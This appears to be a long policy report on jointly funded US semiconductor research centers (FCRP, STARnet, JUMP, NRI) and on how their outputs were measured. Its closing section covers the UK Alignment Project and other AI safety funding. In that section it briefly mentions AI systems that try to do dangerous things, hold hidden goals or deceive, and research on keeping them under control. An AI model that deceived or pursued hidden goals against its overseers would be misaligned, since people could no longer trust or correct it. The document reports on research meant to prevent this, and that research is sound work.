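The STARnet checkpoint was due in mid-2015. Salmon's timeline includes an unexplained "Re-alignment", which could equally refer to the checkpoint or to a change in DARPA's own programs. The winning proposals and the checkpoint decisions do not appear to be public, so what each center promised cannot be compared directly with what it later did.

C-SPIN's team had already changed by then. At launch, DARPA listed 13 universities, including Minnesota. Less than two years later, Minnesota Daily's *Micro tech center rethinks computing* (2014) reported 18 universities and 32 experts. The additions included the University of Nebraska physicists who worked on low-power switching. A center could evidently add people for a long-term problem without waiting for a formal redirection.

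When JUMP replaced STARnet in 2018, spin research lost its own center and became one of four themes at ASCENT, the devices center at Notre Dame, whose 13 universities included Minnesota. If ASCENT had an average JUMP budget and divided it equally among the themes, spin research received about $1.7 million a year, compared with about $5.6 million for C-SPIN. ASCENT still had the ambitious goals of controlling magnetic information with a tenth of a volt and switching it within tens of picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

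Minnesota also opened a separate spintronics center, SMART (unrelated to the SMART USA institute), as part of nCORE, a consortium that NIST had launched. In the University of Minnesota's *New research center based in Minnesota to explore spintronics materials*, associate director Caroline Ross called it a materials-focused center driven by the needs of "well-defined" future computers. Materials research is an early stage, but the center was to choose materials with a particular use in mind, which made its long-term work more clearly relevant than a general search for interesting magnets.

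Computer architecture still had a full center at the University of Michigan, where ADA succeeded C-FAR. ADA aimed to open chip design to more people. According to the university's *New $32M center reimagines how computers are designed* (2018), researchers planned a "plug-and-play" system for building new computers. One ADA project aimed to make memory ten times denser than the standard kind, using ordinary CMOS devices.

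ADA's target decade was further away than C-FAR's, but much of its work was closer to members' current concerns. Its leaders talked about cutting costs and time to market. The Semiconductor Industry Association credits the center with four accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips that do one kind of computation very efficiently. One of them, a low-power design for neural networks, dates from 2019, only a year after ADA opened. Another dates from 2016, before the center existed, so the list may include earlier work by the same researchers.

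Architecture had also become more important to the industry for technical reasons. By a rule of thumb from the 1990s, 80 percent of the improvement in performance came from better devices and 20 percent from architecture. As improvements in devices slowed, more of the gains had to come from architecture. A company could therefore have wanted architecture research more in 2018 than in 2013 even if it was just as willing to wait for results.

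The sponsors thus gave the CMOS-based subject another full center and reduced the more speculative one to part of a center. This is weak evidence that they preferred research they could use sooner. There are only two cases, and the quality of the competing proposals could explain both.

### Complaints about drift and remoteness

FCRP is still the best-documented case of research staying close to members' existing technology. Khan found that it worked mostly within silicon CMOS for much of its first decade. There is less evidence about STARnet. The fullest accounts of C-SPIN's progress come from Lotti, who worked on the center's communications and had little reason to report that sponsors were impatient. Professors who hope to win the next award have a similar reason to keep quiet, and students appear to have said nothing publicly about changes to their projects.

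The opposite complaint, that the work was too remote to use, is also hard to find. The Minnesota Daily described turning C-SPIN's research into usable devices as an obstacle for the center, which was less than two years old, but did not present it as a sponsor's objection.

*NIST & SRC Nanoelectronics Research Initiative* (Welser, 2008) quotes one member company of the NRI, SRC's search for a replacement for the standard transistor. The member, who had attended a center's review that September, said they had learned more about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in two years than they normally would in five or ten. The company was pleased even though no graphene product existed to justify the money. Welser directed the program and chose the quotation, so it doesn't show what less satisfied members thought.

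The NRI also shows that a move toward practical work can be planned rather than a result of drift. In 2008 Welser announced a plan to support many moderate-sized projects until 2010, then concentrate on two or three promising devices and build larger prototypes. The program's leaders were following that plan when they asked its centers to narrow their work in 2011. It would have been drift if the sponsors had promised to keep exploring and then lost patience.

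### The joint centers and SRC's core program

SRC's core program, then called Global Research Collaboration (GRC), paid for university research for its members without DARPA as a partner. In Welser's ordering of SRC's programs, GRC did precompetitive research, FCRP did longer-range precompetitive research, and the NRI looked for a successor to CMOS. He gave no number of years for GRC or FCRP, so it is unclear how much longer FCRP's range was. Roco, an official at the National Science Foundation, put the NRI's research 15 to 20 years ahead.

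Welser expected the NRI to prove a technology before passing it to FCRP, GRC or the companies. This was one way to handle good projects that outgrow their program.

The core program spread its money thinly. In 2008 it had $24 million for 330 projects at 110 universities, or about $73,000 a project, according to Roco. He also counted about $46 million in leverage, presumably money from other funders, which would raise the average to about $212,000. FCRP had roughly 200 professors and 400 students at 38 universities. Its centers let materials researchers and circuit designers work together for several years, which a small grant to one professor would rarely allow. But GRC had five centers of its own, so this way of working did not originate with the joint program.

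The joint centers differed from GRC in DARPA's involvement, the size of their teams and the length of their awards, and any of these could explain their longer horizon. The NRI weakens the case that DARPA was the cause, because it had the longest horizon of the three programs and its federal partners were the National Science Foundation and NIST.

The NRI relied heavily on public money. Welser reported that by 2008 it was receiving about $5 million a year from companies, $2.75 million from NIST and about $15 million from the states, so companies supplied about 22 percent. He said that NIST's arrival had been instrumental in persuading members to extend their funding beyond 2008, though he was promoting the partnership at the time and may have overstated its importance. Still, his account suggests that companies are more likely to stay with very long-term research if a public funder shares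 the cost.

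## What reached products, and how well this is known

SRC and DARPA have published detailed counts of the joint centers' papers, patents and students, along with a few examples of research that moved to a company laboratory or a Pentagon program. There is much less public evidence about products. At least one technology the centers studied is now in chips on sale, but it is hard to show that a center's work helped put it there.

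### Four outcomes

The sponsors of a center could hope for four outcomes:

- papers and patents
- graduates whom member companies hire
- transfer, which happens when a company takes a result into its own development work
- features in products sold

Neither publication nor development guarantees that research will reach a product. A professor can publish fifty papers on a material that no factory ever uses. A company can develop a new circuit for three years and then drop it because it has canceled the chip the circuit was for. Research can also reach products through graduates without leaving a patent, license or report. For example, someone who spends five years on low-power memory and then joins a memory manufacturer may use an idea from that research in a product.

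In its 2018 announcement of JUMP, DARPA described a typical sequence from fundamental research through applied engineering to product development. JUMP was meant to strengthen the beginning of that sequence, so the sponsors did not expect the centers to deliver products themselves. A fair test is whether companies used the results, but most of the published figures concern earlier stages.

### The published counts

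Younkin gave totals for three of the programs in 2023, and SRC's *JUMP2* page has later ones for JUMP 2.0:

| | STARnet | JUMP | JUMP 2.0 (2023) | JUMP 2.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 6,808 | 6,224 | 179 | – |
| Patent applications | 180 | 122 | 11 | 53 |
| Patents issued | 90 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Students | 1,218 | 1,593 | 603 | 1,368 "research scholars" |

Younkin did not clearly label which figures belonged to STARnet and which to JUMP. He marked one set "to date", which fits JUMP, because its patent applications could still have been pending in 2023. Comparable totals for FCRP, the longest of the programs, do not appear to be public.

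#### Papers and patents

STARnet's count works out to one publication per $30,000 of its budget, and JUMP's to one per $33,000. STARnet had about 188 faculty members in 2017, so each would have averaged about seven publications a year on $215,000 of annual funding. A busy engineering group can publish that much, but probably not on that amount alone, so other grants very likely also supported the work behind some of the papers.

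By 2023, half of STARnet's patent applications had led to patents, and the program had produced one patent for every $2.2 million spent. JUMP had produced one for every $10 million, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its inventions, because patent offices often take years to decide and JUMP had ended only months earlier.

JUMP 2.0's researchers filed 28 of their 53 patent applications in 2025. If they kept that pace through 2027, they would finish with about 108, somewhat fewer than JUMP's researchers had filed by 2023, despite a larger budget. But companies and professors can choose to patent less, so a lower count would not necessarily mean fewer inventions. A patent also doesn't show that anyone used the invention, only that an examiner found it new and patentable.

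Figures for SRC as a whole have the same limits. In an undated presentation, SRC reported that more than $1.6 billion had been invested across its research programs, which had produced 43,070 technical documents, 377 patents and 677 software tools. The documents include papers, conference talks and reports, so one experiment could easily be counted three times. The software tools are more relevant here because a company can use them as soon as it receives them. But the total does not show how many companies did so, or how many of the tools came from the joint centers.

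#### Graduates

The student counts measure training, and SRC appears to have counted everyone who passed through a program. DARPA reported 628 students in STARnet in 2017, about half of Younkin's total. Lewis (2018) reported more than 500 graduate students in JUMP, about a third of the later figure, in *ERI Kickoff and Page 3 Team Announcement*.

SRC lists students "graduated/hired" among the direct outputs it uses to assess its impact, so it probably keeps some record of where they went. Younkin's totals do not separate students who joined member companies from those who went to nonmembers, universities or other industries. Even a count of hires could overstate the programs' effect, because a company like Intel recruits engineers from these universities whether or not it paid for their research.

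#### New DARPA programs

Younkin also listed DARPA programs that he credited to long-range research in the centers: nine for STARnet and seven for JUMP, plus some unnamed special projects. This is a form of transfer, though to other research programs rather than to companies.

The dates make some of the credit doubtful. Two of the programs listed under JUMP are IDEA, on automating chip design, and POSH, on freely shared hardware designs. Lewis introduced their teams in July 2018, less than seven months after the JUMP centers opened. DARPA had defined both programs and chosen the teams by then, so results from JUMP can hardly have prompted them. The same professors' earlier work under STARnet might have prompted them, or Younkin may simply have grouped the programs by period.

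#### The Pentagon's own measures

The Department of Defense's *Government/Industry Co-sponsorship of University Research* (2006), a sheet from its budget request, describes how FCRP was judged. The department tracked each project's technical milestones, papers and talks. For each center, it also tracked contacts with other centers, military laboratories and companies. For the whole program, DARPA counted the technologies that had moved to other DARPA programs or found another sponsor, and surveyed experts in industry and government about the technologies' impact.

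Those last measures come closest to measuring transfer. The survey could have been valuable because engineers inside the companies know what they used, but the sheet has no survey results. The department also left the table's columns for planned and actual improvement in performance blank for fiscal 2006.

An earlier sheet, the Department of Defense's *Government/Industry Co-sponsorship of University Research* (2001), is even less informative. Under accomplishments for fiscal 2000, the department listed a plan, writing that design concepts and wiring schemes "will be expressed in prototype devices".

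### Five lines of research

The sponsors' documents link some research to particular centers, but they rarely identify its other funders and do not trace any of it to a named product. Even *STARnet established*, an entry in DARPA's timeline of its innovations, describes the program's funding and aims without naming a resulting product.

#### A processor that corrects its own errors

By fiscal 2005, FCRP's Berkeley-led design center had developed a way to build fast, low-power processors. The method combined a processor core running at very low voltage with a checking circuit that corrected the core's errors.

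Lowering a chip's voltage saves energy because the energy used each time a circuit switches rises with the square of the voltage. A core running at 80 percent of its normal voltage needs only 64 percent of the energy (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Below a certain voltage, signals become too slow or too weak and the core makes mistakes, so designers normally stay well above that level. A checking circuit lets them go closer to it, or below it. If checking and correction increased energy use by a tenth, the core would still use only about 70 percent of the original amount.

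The center had been open for seven years by then. For fiscal 2006, the Department of Defense described nearly the same work as continuing and named no company that had adopted the method. On this evidence, the research was still only a technical result. Later processors with error correction might have drawn on it, but showing this would require a designer's account or a citation in a company's own papers.

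#### FinFET circuits

In an ordinary transistor of the time, current flowed through a flat strip of silicon beneath a control electrode called the gate. In a finFET, the silicon stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around it, which improves control of the current and reduces leakage. In fiscal 2005, the FCRP center at Carnegie Mellon was studying how finFETs behaved and what circuits made with them could do.

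Intel began selling processors with finFETs in 2012, and other leading manufacturers followed. This makes finFETs the clearest example of a technology that a joint center studied and that later reached mass production. The first of these processors went on sale eleven years after the center started and seven years after the reported study.

Researchers had already built finFETs in the 1990s, before the Carnegie Mellon center opened. The center worked on how to use a device that others had invented. Its results may have helped designers prepare for the switch to finFETs, or Intel may have learned everything it needed from its own laboratories. A list of "FCRP technologies now in products" could include finFETs even if no one at Intel had read the center's papers.

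#### A glass package for very fast radio signals

A better documented transfer came from ASCENT, the JUMP devices center at Notre Dame. Younkin reported that its researchers had embedded a chip in a glass interposer, a layer that connects the chips inside a package, and built an antenna into the same glass. The antenna worked in the D-band, at frequencies above 100 gigahertz. Younkin called this a world first and said the technology went to SHIP, a Pentagon program on advanced chip packaging.

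Keeping the chip close to the antenna matters at these frequencies because signals fade quickly along a wire. The transfer took five years or a little more after the center opened, which is fast for research the sponsors had described as long-term. But packaging is also closer to manufacturing than a new kind of transistor is.

The recipient, SHIP, was a government program. Younkin did not name any company that received the technology or any equipment that would contain it, so only the transfer is documented. SHIP's managers would be a better source than SRC on how much they used it.

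#### Computing with very long vectors

Younkin's other example of work with a member company comes from CRISP, the JUMP center on memory and processing. A UC San Diego professor led the center's research on hyperdimensional computing, which SRC presented as a success story for JUMP and Intel Labs.

In hyperdimensional computing, a machine represents each item, such as a word or an image, by a very long string of numbers. If each string has 10,000 random bits, two unrelated strings will match in about 5,000 places, and rarely in more than about 150 above or below that. If faulty hardware flips a tenth of the bits in one string, the damaged copy still matches the original in 9,000 places, so the machine can easily recognize it. The method therefore suits cheap or unreliable circuits, and its operations are simple enough that a chip could carry them out inside its memory.

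Intel's involvement is good evidence that a member company found the research interesting, but weaker evidence that the research reached products, because Intel Labs does its own research and a joint project there can end without affecting any product group. UC San Diego has continued in the same general field and now leads PRISM, the JUMP 2.0 center on memory and storage.

#### Processors based on electron spin

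Research on spin-based processors received a lot of money, but as of late 2026, no company appears to sell a general-purpose processor that computes mainly with spin. Several companies do sell memory that stores data using spin. If C-SPIN got an average share of STARnet's budget, it had about $34 million over five years. NIST, state governments and companies also paid for related work under SRC's other programs.

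That does not yet contradict the center's director, who forecast an almost entirely spin-based computer by about 2030. But the fast spin-based computers that Lotti pictured for 2025 did not arrive.

SRC's emphasis has also shifted away from spintronics. Younkin's summary of each program's main subjects listed spintronics under STARnet, a spin-based memory under JUMP, and nothing on spin under JUMP 2.0. His lists were short, and a center such as SUPREME may still be doing some of this work, but they are consistent with the smaller role that spin had under JUMP.

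Members may still have gained from learning which of C-SPIN's materials failed. This benefit would not appear in a count of products, and companies would have little reason to announce it.

### How the credit changes with the question

A center can contribute to a product that would have appeared at the same time without it. For the glass package, the assessment of the center's role depends heavily on whether someone asks if the center contributed or if the package would have appeared as soon without it.

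Suppose, purely for illustration, that the package goes into a military radio and saves $10 million a year for fifteen years, or $150 million in total. Suppose also that ASCENT paid for a quarter of the underlying research, and that without ASCENT another laboratory would have produced an equally good package two years later. The center's credit could then be any of these:

| Claim | Credit |
|---|---|
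| The center contributed to the savings | $150 million |
| The center earned credit in proportion to its share of the research cost | $37.5 million |
| The center made the savings start two years earlier | $20 million |

All three figures describe the same events. SRC could truthfully use the first in a presentation, but a budget analyst deciding whether to renew the program should want the last. The last figure would also rise to $150 million if nobody else would ever have developed the package, and would fall below $1 million if another team was only a month behind.

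The calculation requires a date for when the package would have arrived without ASCENT. It is even harder for the government or a member company, which must also ask whether ASCENT's researchers would have done the same work on other grants.

#### Many funders

Laboratories that receive center money usually have other funding too. A professor may pay one student with center money, another from a National Science Foundation grant and a third from a company contract, and all three may work on the same chip. The list of funders in their paper would not normally show which one paid for the decisive experiment.

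The center's share looks even smaller when later spending is included. *American Semiconductor Research*, a 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, describes the development of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's most advanced chips. DARPA paid for early research when many in the industry thought the method infeasible, and Sematech worked on it with partners for more than fifteen years. Companies including ASML, Intel, Samsung and TSMC then invested $10 billion to $17 billion to make it commercially viable. JUMP's whole five-year budget equals about 1 to 2 percent of that investment.

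Early research would get almost none of the credit if credit were divided by cost, but it was indispensable if the companies would not have started without it. The example also shows that a publicly funded program can succeed technically while much of the resulting business goes abroad, since the only supplier of these machines, ASML, is Dutch.

#### Secrecy and forgetting

Companies seldom explain where an idea in a chip came from. Doing so could help competitors learn how the chip works, and if the idea came from a university, it could lead to a dispute about royalties. A member company might therefore use a center's results heavily without saying so.

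Often the company may not know either. An engineer might hear a student's talk in 2006, forget the details and use something similar in 2014. By then the student may work at the same company. Surveys can recover part of this history if someone conducts them early enough, so the answers to DARPA's expert surveys would be useful.

#### Long delays

Under the sponsors' target dates, it is too early to judge most of the centers by whether their research reached products. The period when the sponsors expected the research to be used ended in 2011 for the Berkeley-led center, but it runs until 2030 for JUMP and 2035 for JUMP 2.0.

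Only FCRP's research has clearly had time to reach the market, but SRC's totals for that program are missing. The best figures are for JUMP 2.0, which has probably produced almost no products yet.

The low odds of any one project reaching a product add to the problem. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that one or two innovations in volume production require a large portfolio of early bets. If each project independently had a 1 percent chance of reaching a product, a center with twenty projects would have an 82 percent chance of producing none (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). For all 274 projects that SRC had counted in JUMP 2.0 by February 2026, the chance of none would be about 6 percent. The 1 percent is only an assumption, and real projects aren't independent. Still, a lack of products is weak evidence of failure for a single center and would be more worrying for an entire program.

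#### No comparison group

Ideally, an evaluator would compare the centers with similar teams that got no center money. The natural choice is the teams that lost the competitions, especially those the sponsors had invited to write full proposals. If more of the winners' ideas were later adopted than the losers', the program might deserve some credit.

Comparing the winning teams with the losing ones would still be difficult. Each competition since 2012 produced only six or seven winners, and the sponsors chose them because they looked stronger. Some of the losing professors joined winning teams, and others probably found different grants. SRC and DARPA do not appear to have published the list of finalists.

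Comparing member companies with nonmembers can understate a center's benefits, because professors publish much of their work and nonmembers can read it. If a chipmaker outside the program uses a center's results to improve its products, the center has done more good, but the difference between members and nonmembers shrinks.

### What outside assessments found

#### The 2003 recommendation

*Securing the Future*, a 2003 report by a National Academies committee, contains the best-known outside recommendation on FCRP. It suggested that programs like FCRP could usefully receive "substantially increased direct government funding".

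Its evidence cannot have come from products, because the research was supposed to take around a decade to reach use. Of the four centers then open, two had started in 1998 and two in 2001.

The committee argued mainly from need. The federal share of US research and development spending had fallen from about 48 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1999, and companies spent most of their own money on product development. The number of electrical engineering graduates had dropped since 1988. The committee argued that more money for university centers would support basic research and attract students. These were reasonable grounds for expanding a young program, since waiting for products would have delayed the decision until about 2007, but they were not evidence of how well FCRP worked.

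The committee relied on Sematech as evidence that research consortia work. Sematech's members had kept paying after federal support ended in 1996, foreign companies had joined, and other countries had copied the model. But Sematech worked on manufacturing technology that its members needed soon, so its success is weak evidence that consortia work for university research on devices that might be useful ten years later.

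It is also unknown whether companies would keep the joint centers going alone, as Sematech's members did, because DARPA or another part of the Pentagon has always paid a share. Companies have paid since 1998, which suggests that they get something from the program. But with other funders paying for most of the research, a company could find its dues worthwhile just for recruiting.

#### Studies of Sematech

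The committee acknowledged that the contributions of research consortia are hard to measure. In the same volume, *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) found only three studies of Sematech "with any claim to rigor", although Sematech was the most prominent research consortium in the country.

One study, by Link, Teece and Finan, estimated the return to members on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Members had never consistently tracked what their membership was worth, so the study relied on companies willing to give a number and counted a benefit as zero when a company declined to guess. That probably made the estimated return too low, but the numbers companies did give were also open to doubt.

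Irwin and Klenow compared companies' research spending as a share of sales from 1971 to 1993. Membership in Sematech seemed to reduce that share slightly, though the effect was only marginally significant. They concluded that members had mostly saved money by avoiding duplicate work.

A fall in spending does not have to mean less useful research. In the models Flamm and Wang reviewed, the research that benefits company 1 is

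effective research = H₁ + βH₂

where H₁ is its own spending, H₂ is a rival's, and β is the fraction of the rival's research that spills over to it. If both companies spend $10 million and β is 0.2, each has effective research of $12 million. If they share everything, β is 1, and they can reach the same $12 million by spending $6 million each. Their combined spending falls by 40 percent and neither has less knowledge to work with.

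Flamm and Wang therefore disputed Irwin and Klenow's conclusion that savings of this kind gave the government no reason to pay. According to the National Academies, Flamm and Wang's estimates also suggested that Sematech somewhat reduced its members' research spending.

The third study, a dissertation by Horrigan, looked at stock prices after Sematech's technical announcements. Members that made chips and used them in their own systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while specialized chipmakers such as Intel gained little. Some nonmembers also seemed to benefit.

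These methods would work poorly for the joint centers. Sematech had a planned budget of $200 million a year, large enough that its effect on company spending might show up in the data. JUMP had about $40 million a year, and the US chip industry spent more than a thousand times as much, $50 billion, on research and development in 2021. Any effect on members' total research budgets would be too small to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes. Stock prices would also be a poor measure, since investors have little reason to react to a laboratory result that may be a decade from use.

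#### Studies of SRC

Logar, Anadon and Narayanamurti (2014), in *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, examined SRC as a whole and judged it a success. They credited it with satisfying its member companies, training thousands of graduate students for jobs there, and keeping overhead low. They thought other research organizations, including federal ones, could adopt some of its practices, such as frequent contact between funders and researchers.

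The study by Logar and colleagues is more useful on how SRC works and why companies stay than on what reached products. The article names executives and engineers from Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries, Applied Materials and Mentor Graphics, who were apparently among those interviewed. They can say whether their companies valued the research, but they can't easily say what would have happened without it. Companies that had left SRC might have given less favorable answers.

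Research on the NRI, SRC's search for a replacement for the standard transistor, has similar limits. The summary of a National Science Foundation project in Grantome, a database of research grants, concludes that such partnerships "may offer a potential response" for companies and governments facing long-term technical problems. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one industry case.

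The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Consortia Analysis and Recommendations Trade Study* covered a wider range of semiconductor partnerships. The institute spent six months looking for lessons the US government could apply to new programs. Lessons about management can be sound even when no one has measured a program's effect on products, but they don't show what that effect was.

Neither Younkin's presentation nor the Pentagon's 2001 and 2006 budget sheets cite an independent evaluation of the joint centers. Evaluation is also weak outside chip research. *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a "dearth of systematic analysis and evaluation" of federal policy toward research partnerships in general.

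#### Programs with better records

The National Science Foundation's Engineering Research Centers, which also bring universities and companies together, show that a funder can publish figures closer to products. The ERC Association (2010) reported 624 patents, 2,097 patent and software licenses, and 142 new companies that employed 1,452 people from 1985 to 2009. By fiscal 2018 the totals had reached 851 patents and 223 companies, according to the ERC Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering*. A contractor collects the data every year, according to the same source.

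A license at least shows that someone wanted permission to use an invention. But the funding can't be credited with all the licenses and companies, because some of the inventors would have started a business anyway. License counts could also miss much of the use of the joint centers' inventions, because members may not need a separate license if they already have rights to them.

The Pentagon has gone further with its SMART scholarships, which support science and engineering students and are unrelated to the chip institutes of the same name. It asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, to evaluate the scholarships. That organization published two reports in 2018 and later extended the evaluation to students who received awards up to 2022.

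A similar study could follow the joint centers' graduates and compare them with students from the same departments who worked on ordinary grants. It could show how many graduates went to member companies and whether they were more likely to do so than their classmates. It would not show which chips contain a center's ideas, but employment is much easier to trace than the origin of a circuit.

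## AI safety research paid for jointly by governments and companies

The closest AI counterpart to the chip programs is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. AISI is a government organization that studies serious risks from AI. The fund combines money from governments, AI companies and philanthropies to support research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. By February 2026 the partners had put up £27 million and chosen 60 projects.

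In the United States, the National Science Foundation had already shared the cost of related research twice, first with Amazon and later with philanthropic donors.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The fund started with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first partners, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and two British research funders. OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department were among the partners that joined in February 2026. The new money came to £12 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

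OpenAI is the only AI developer whose payment is public. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which is 21 percent of the fund and almost half of the increase. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not state Microsoft's amount. Canada's institute is contributing up to $1 million for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that handles the money. The partners do not appear to have published what Anthropic or the UK government pays, so outsiders cannot calculate the companies' share, which was 60 percent under JUMP.

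Known company contributions come to as much as £10.6 million, including up to £5 million in credits for AWS's cloud computers. CIFAR described the credits as an addition to the fund, which would make the companies' share roughly 33 percent of a £32 million total. If the £27 million already includes the credits, the share is roughly 39 percent. Payments from Anthropic and Microsoft would raise both figures.

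Credits are worth less than cash to most researchers because credits can't be used to pay salaries. A team testing safeguards on large models might use £100,000 of computing in a few months, while a mathematician working on proofs might need almost none. Credits also cost the donor less than their face value. If running the machines costs AWS 60 percent of its list price, £5 million in credits costs the company £3 million, or less if the machines would otherwise be idle.

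Official descriptions of the £27 million total have changed. In February the government described it as available. In March the AI minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), gave it as "up to £27m". By August AISI reported on its website that it had awarded over £27 million in the first round. If that is right, the average project received about £450,000. At OpenAI's exchange rate, the round comes to about $36 million, roughly three-quarters of JUMP 2.0's annual spending.

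Unlike the chip companies and DARPA, the partners also don't seem to pay into a single pool. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant. Universities and nonprofits receive grants, while companies that apply may instead receive venture capital. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), each recipient contracts with the funder or funders supporting its project. Two projects in the same round can therefore have different funders and conditions.

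### Who chose the projects

The AI Security Institute (AISI) set the research priorities in *Our priority research areas* around two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Both are much broader than a theme in a chip program, and AISI also accepted proposals outside its listed areas if they were relevant to AI safety.

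Applicants had six weeks to submit an outline, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. AISI's research sponsors, the staff assigned to work with applicants, reviewed the outlines for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five. Shortlisted teams then spent about four weeks improving their plans with a sponsor. A separate panel assessed the plans, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel so that they could not argue for proposals they had helped to write.

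In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned 112 days from launch to the last funding decision, less than half the 244 days for JUMP 2.0. It allowed one week to review the outlines and received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which was about 7 percent of the outlines and 59 percent of the shortlist. It announced the winners in February 2026, three months after the planned date for decisions, though it may have told them earlier.

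As in the chip competitions, the funders could influence the research through this advice before the full proposal. But the sponsors who gave the advice worked for AISI, whereas the chip companies had reviewed outlines themselves.

The AI companies' influence is harder to judge. OpenAI stated that its grant created no new selection process and did not influence the existing one. The dates support this for the first round, since applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its grant. OpenAI said the money would fund more projects that had already passed review. At the average award, the £5.6 million grant would cover about twelve projects.

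However, OpenAI's statement covers only OpenAI. AISI's guidance lets each funder in the coalition "review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could have used that right to support only projects that suited it. AISI does not appear to have published which partners used the right, or which partner paid for which project.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says outside advisers guide the fund's research direction. One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first review onward, and there is no public sign that the advisers voted on individual awards. But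 in a field this small, the people best qualified to advise a fund are often connected to its donors or applicants.

### What the grants pay for

AISI recommended awards of 4 to 6 months for projects it funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the fund in general, compared with up to five years for a chip center. The money can pay a doctoral student for the length of the project but is not meant to cover a full four-year PhD, so a professor with the longest recommended grant would have to find other money for half of a new student's degree.

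AISI wanted projects to begin within about two weeks of signing, and one applicant pointed out at a webinar that this left no time to hire anyone. AISI replied that teams could build recruitment into their timetable. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones, so a small nonprofit may need savings to cover its first salaries. But the fund pays all eligible costs and doesn't require matching money from applicants.

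Short awards can fund long-term research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. An optimizer can arrive at any of many solutions that perform about equally well, and developers can't easily predict which. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers anticipate the outcome and steer training away from unsafe solutions. The team plans to test it at a meaningful scale, but any use in a company's largest training runs could be years away.

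Two other grants fund very different kinds of research. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden goals. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Among other topics, they are studying memory, because a developer can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with an employee.

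Recipients own their inventions, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide license to use them and can pass that license on to others. AISI did not state whether companies in the coalition automatically receive a license, as SRC members do. AISI decides case by case whether to restrict publication, and warned that projects with venture capital might face more restrictions.

### Access to models

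The fund now offers credits for cloud computing and for companies' programming interfaces, which let researchers send questions to a model over the internet and read its answers. Access through these interfaces is enough for many experiments on a model's behavior, but usually not for examining its internal calculations or retraining it with a new method. AISI's published terms do not guarantee the access needed for either. When the fund launched, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted how much a voluntary coalition could achieve while the most powerful systems were largely in private hands.

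OpenAI argued that AI developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It particularly wanted work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped scaling. DARPA made a similar argument in 1996 for research outside the chip industry's roadmap.

Outside researchers need help to test their ideas on the strongest models. Suppose a university team develops a way to detect deception in a small, freely available model. Only the developer of a frontier model can check whether the method works there, and the fund's published terms do not require a company to run the test, adopt the method or explain why it declined. Researchers, however, have to show in their applications how others could use the results. AISI could help informally, since its staff have priority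 access to leading models, but it did not offer that access to grant holders.

### First results and the missing second round

It is too early to judge the research, because only the shortest projects should have finished by now. A two-year project that began in March 2026 will run until March 2028.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, an early paper by outside researchers the fund supported, appeared in September 2026. Midtraining comes between a language model's initial training on a huge body of text and its final adjustment for use, and developers can use it to teach a model how they want it to behave. OpenAI, one of the fund's donors, is also examining alignment midtraining and had published its own study in March. The researchers had a second grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, so credit is as hard to assign here as it was for the chip centers.

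The fund's future is less certain than it seemed at launch. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. By August, applications were still closed, and the AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason. The chip companies and the Pentagon also cut back their early plans, but they kept the first centers open and added others within three years.

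AISI has smaller programs of its own. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and its Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems such as power grids and financial markets. AISI asked for Challenge Fund research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This requirement applied to the research, whereas DARPA's 1996 "new money" rule applied to the funders. The Alignment Project's published criteria include neither requirement.

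### The National Science Foundation's two programs

In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to university research on fairness in AI. The research included ways to detect and correct systems that treat groups of people differently without good reason, such as face recognition that makes more mistakes on darker skin. NSF ran the competitions and said Amazon would not help choose the winners.

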